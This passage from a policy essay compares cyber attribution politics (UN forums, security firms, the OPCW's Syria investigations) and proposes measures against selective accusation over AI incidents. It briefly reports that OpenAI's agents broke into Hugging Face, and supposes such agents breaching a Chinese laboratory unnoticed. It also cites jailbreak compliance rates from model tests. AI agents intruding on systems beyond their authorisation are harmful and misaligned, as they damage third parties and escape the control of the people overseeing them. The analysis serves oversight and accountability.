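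The governments that asked for a neutral judge included some of the most frequently accused, while those that accuse most often wanted to keep deciding for themselves who was responsible. Each position served the states that took it. China's call for a neutral judge would be more convincing if it had submitted its own accusation about the National Time Service Center to outside examiners in 2025.

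The *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025) reaffirmed the 11 voluntary norms and passed the work to a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism. Kastelic notes that the report doesn't record the discussions on attribution. The Global Mechanism started in March 2026 and held its first substantive session on 20–24 July, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*.

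Members of the UN Global Mechanism have already disagreed over procedure. Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* reports that Russia, supported by Iran, China and others, wanted states to approve the facilitators of its working groups by consensus, while the EU and many others wanted the chair to be free to choose them. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) records that Russia pressed for legally binding agreements at the July session. A forum in which some states insist on consensus even over facilitators is unlikely to create a body that could accuse one of its members.

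### Many accusers instead of one

Kristen Eichensehr, a law professor, said at a workshop in May 2020 that a new central body might bring clarity and neutral authority. According to the Internet Governance Project's summary, she said it should supplement the existing accusers, because different accusers convince different audiences.

The hack of the Democratic National Committee supports her case for having several accusers instead of a single body. CrowdStrike blamed Russian hackers by June 2016, while the US government waited until October and then published no evidence with its statement. A single body that moved at the pace of its most hesitant member would have been slower than CrowdStrike. Several accusers can also check each other's work and find operations that one of them would have ignored. Citizen Lab exposed the Saudi-linked spying on Omar Abdulaziz, which commercial firms had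 little reason to investigate.

The argument is weaker for Western operations, because many of the firms share the same reason to stay silent. Davis and colleagues list six well-known firms that investigate attacks. FireEye, CrowdStrike, Novetta and Symantec were American, Kaspersky was Russian, and the sixth was Japanese. The CIA's investment fund had helped finance FireEye, and FireEye's chief executive had expressed reservations about publicising attacks backed by the United States.

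Suppose each of five firms has a 10 percent chance of naming the government behind a Western operation it has found. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 41 percent. If they all depend on the goodwill of the same government and react the same way, the chance stays at 10 percent, however many firms there are. Security firms' long silence about Regin is closer to the second case.

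Agreement between accusers can also be less independent than it looks. At the 2020 workshop, the attribution specialist Timo Steffens pointed out that investigators often build on earlier conclusions. In the WannaCry and NotPetya cases, they assigned the malware to hacking groups that others had already linked to North Korea and Russia, without finding new evidence about the state. If ten firms did this, they would all be relying on the same earlier judgement.

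Eichensehr's case therefore depends on a wider range of accusers. Chinese firms accuse the United States, but they publish too little evidence for outsiders to check their claims and are close to their own government. RUSI's *Global South Cyber Attribution Taskforce* is studying public accusations by non-Western countries, including some against Western states. Accusers from countries such as Brazil or India would add more to the record than another firm in California, if they had the skills and published their evidence.

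### How the chemical weapons inspectors got to name culprits

Investigators of chemical attacks in Syria already do something close to what these proposals describe. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the treaty that bans such weapons. Grindal and colleagues credit its reputation to its own laboratory and a network of more than 20 certified laboratories in many countries.

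At first the OPCW's mission in Syria could say whether someone had used chemical weapons, but not who. In 2015 the UN Security Council created a joint UN-OPCW team to identify the users. It blamed both the Syrian government and Islamic State. In November 2017, weeks after the team held Syria responsible for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, Russia vetoed the team's renewal. Britain and other countries then took the question to the OPCW's members, where no country has a veto. In June 2018 the members voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify the perpetrators itself. Russia, Syria and Iran were among those opposed.

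The resulting Investigation and Identification Team published its first findings in April 2020:

| Attack | Substance | Whom the team held responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Ltamenah, March 2017 (three attacks) | Sarin and chlorine | Syrian air force |
| Saraqib, February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| Douma, April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| Marea, September 2015 | Mustard agent | Islamic State |

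The team's standard of proof is "reasonable grounds to believe", well below the criminal standard. Syria refused to cooperate with the team, and Syria and Russia rejected both its findings and its right to make them. Russia also cited former inspectors who disputed an earlier OPCW report on Douma. The team still published its findings, and in April 2021 OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights.

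The OPCW was able to name a government over the objections of a permanent member of the Security Council because its members could decide by vote. Cyber proposals that require consensus would not allow this. But a majority can also favor its allies. The members gave the OPCW's investigation team a mandate only for Syria, so its record can't show whether it would name a Western ally.

Hacking would also be harder to judge than chemical attacks, because the treaty that bans chemical weapons has no equivalent for malware. Investigators could compare sarin from the attacks in Syria with material from the country's declared stocks, but code is weaker evidence of who was responsible because hackers can copy it from each other. If the UN gave a cyber team a similar mandate by majority vote, the choice of country to investigate would probably decide much of the outcome.

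### Applying the lessons to AI

Accusations about AI are newer, and governments have fewer habits to unlearn. Six measures could reduce selectivity, each in a different way:

| Measure | Form of selectivity it mainly addresses | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Common thresholds | Over-accusation | None for released models, test results for unreleased ones |
| Published evidence standards | Over-accusation | The accuser's own records |
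| Mandatory self-reporting | Omission | A regulator able to demand a developer's records |
| Evaluators inside laboratories | Omission | Staff, systems and unreleased models |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Omission | A company's internal controls |
| US-China incident channel | Over-accusation | Whatever each government chooses to tell the other |

**Common thresholds.** Governments could agree on what counts as unsafe before they know whose model will fail. Suppose a model had to refuse at least 80 percent of overtly malicious requests under a fixed set of jailbreaks. DeepSeek's most secure model would fail badly. But the four American models' pooled compliance rate of 8 percent could also hide a failure, because three models at 2 percent and one at 26 would average 8. A threshold therefore works only if the tester publishes a result for each model. If the tester must also publish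 every failure, the rule addresses selective reporting as well.

**Published evidence standards.** At the 2020 workshop, Eichensehr proposed that an accusing state should release enough evidence for others to replicate or corroborate its finding. The American tests of DeepSeek come close to this standard, but the September advisory on distillation does not. The agencies' records may contain customers' data, so publishing them all would be unreasonable. Independent reviewers could instead examine them under confidentiality agreements like those RAND proposed for its consortium.

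A finding about the facts would not settle every dispute. GCSP's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), by a group of Chinese and European experts, stresses that only legal attribution can establish that a state has committed a wrongful act. Strict standards also do not make governments accuse their friends, and may give them a respectable excuse for silence, since a government can always say that the evidence falls short.

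**Mandatory self-reporting.** Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will add a 72-hour deadline from January 2027. These laws require companies to report their own failures to their home authorities, and no cyber norm calls for intelligence agencies to do the same. But California counts a loss of control over a model as an incident only if it kills or injures someone, so it is doubtful that the law covers a breach like the one at Hugging Face. The state will also publish only anonymised summaries, which will not identify who was affected. Neither law covers classified government projects.

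**Evaluators inside laboratories.** Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He committed Anthropic to the idea, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. METR's staff arrived at OpenAI only after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Embedded evaluators would already be there and could see a dangerous project before it harmed anyone. No other measure discussed here would let outsiders do that.

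How useful evaluators are depends on their contracts. An evaluator who needs the company's permission to publish can still inform the company, but can't publicly correct its omissions without its consent. Nationality also matters, as it does for security firms. American evaluators in American laboratories would reassure American regulators more than Chinese regulators. Evaluators from several countries would be more credible abroad, but security officials trying to prevent model theft would probably resist admitting them.

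**The White House accord.** On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord that promises internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". Such an auditor usually checks whether a company follows its own rules, which is narrower than testing what its models can do. The accord has no legal force and does not cover foreign developers or government laboratories. If the auditors report only to the boards, the accord will give the public no new reason to believe that Washington would expose a reckless American project.

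**The US-China channel.** After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. They planned to hold the next exchange by November, but it is unclear whether it took place.

Such a channel would be most useful when an accusation is sincere but mistaken. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese laboratory, Beijing could have asked Washington about it privately before blaming the US government, though Washington might have answered wrongly until OpenAI noticed what its agents had done. China would then have avoided a false accusation, but the two governments could also have agreed to keep the breach secret from the public once the facts were clear.
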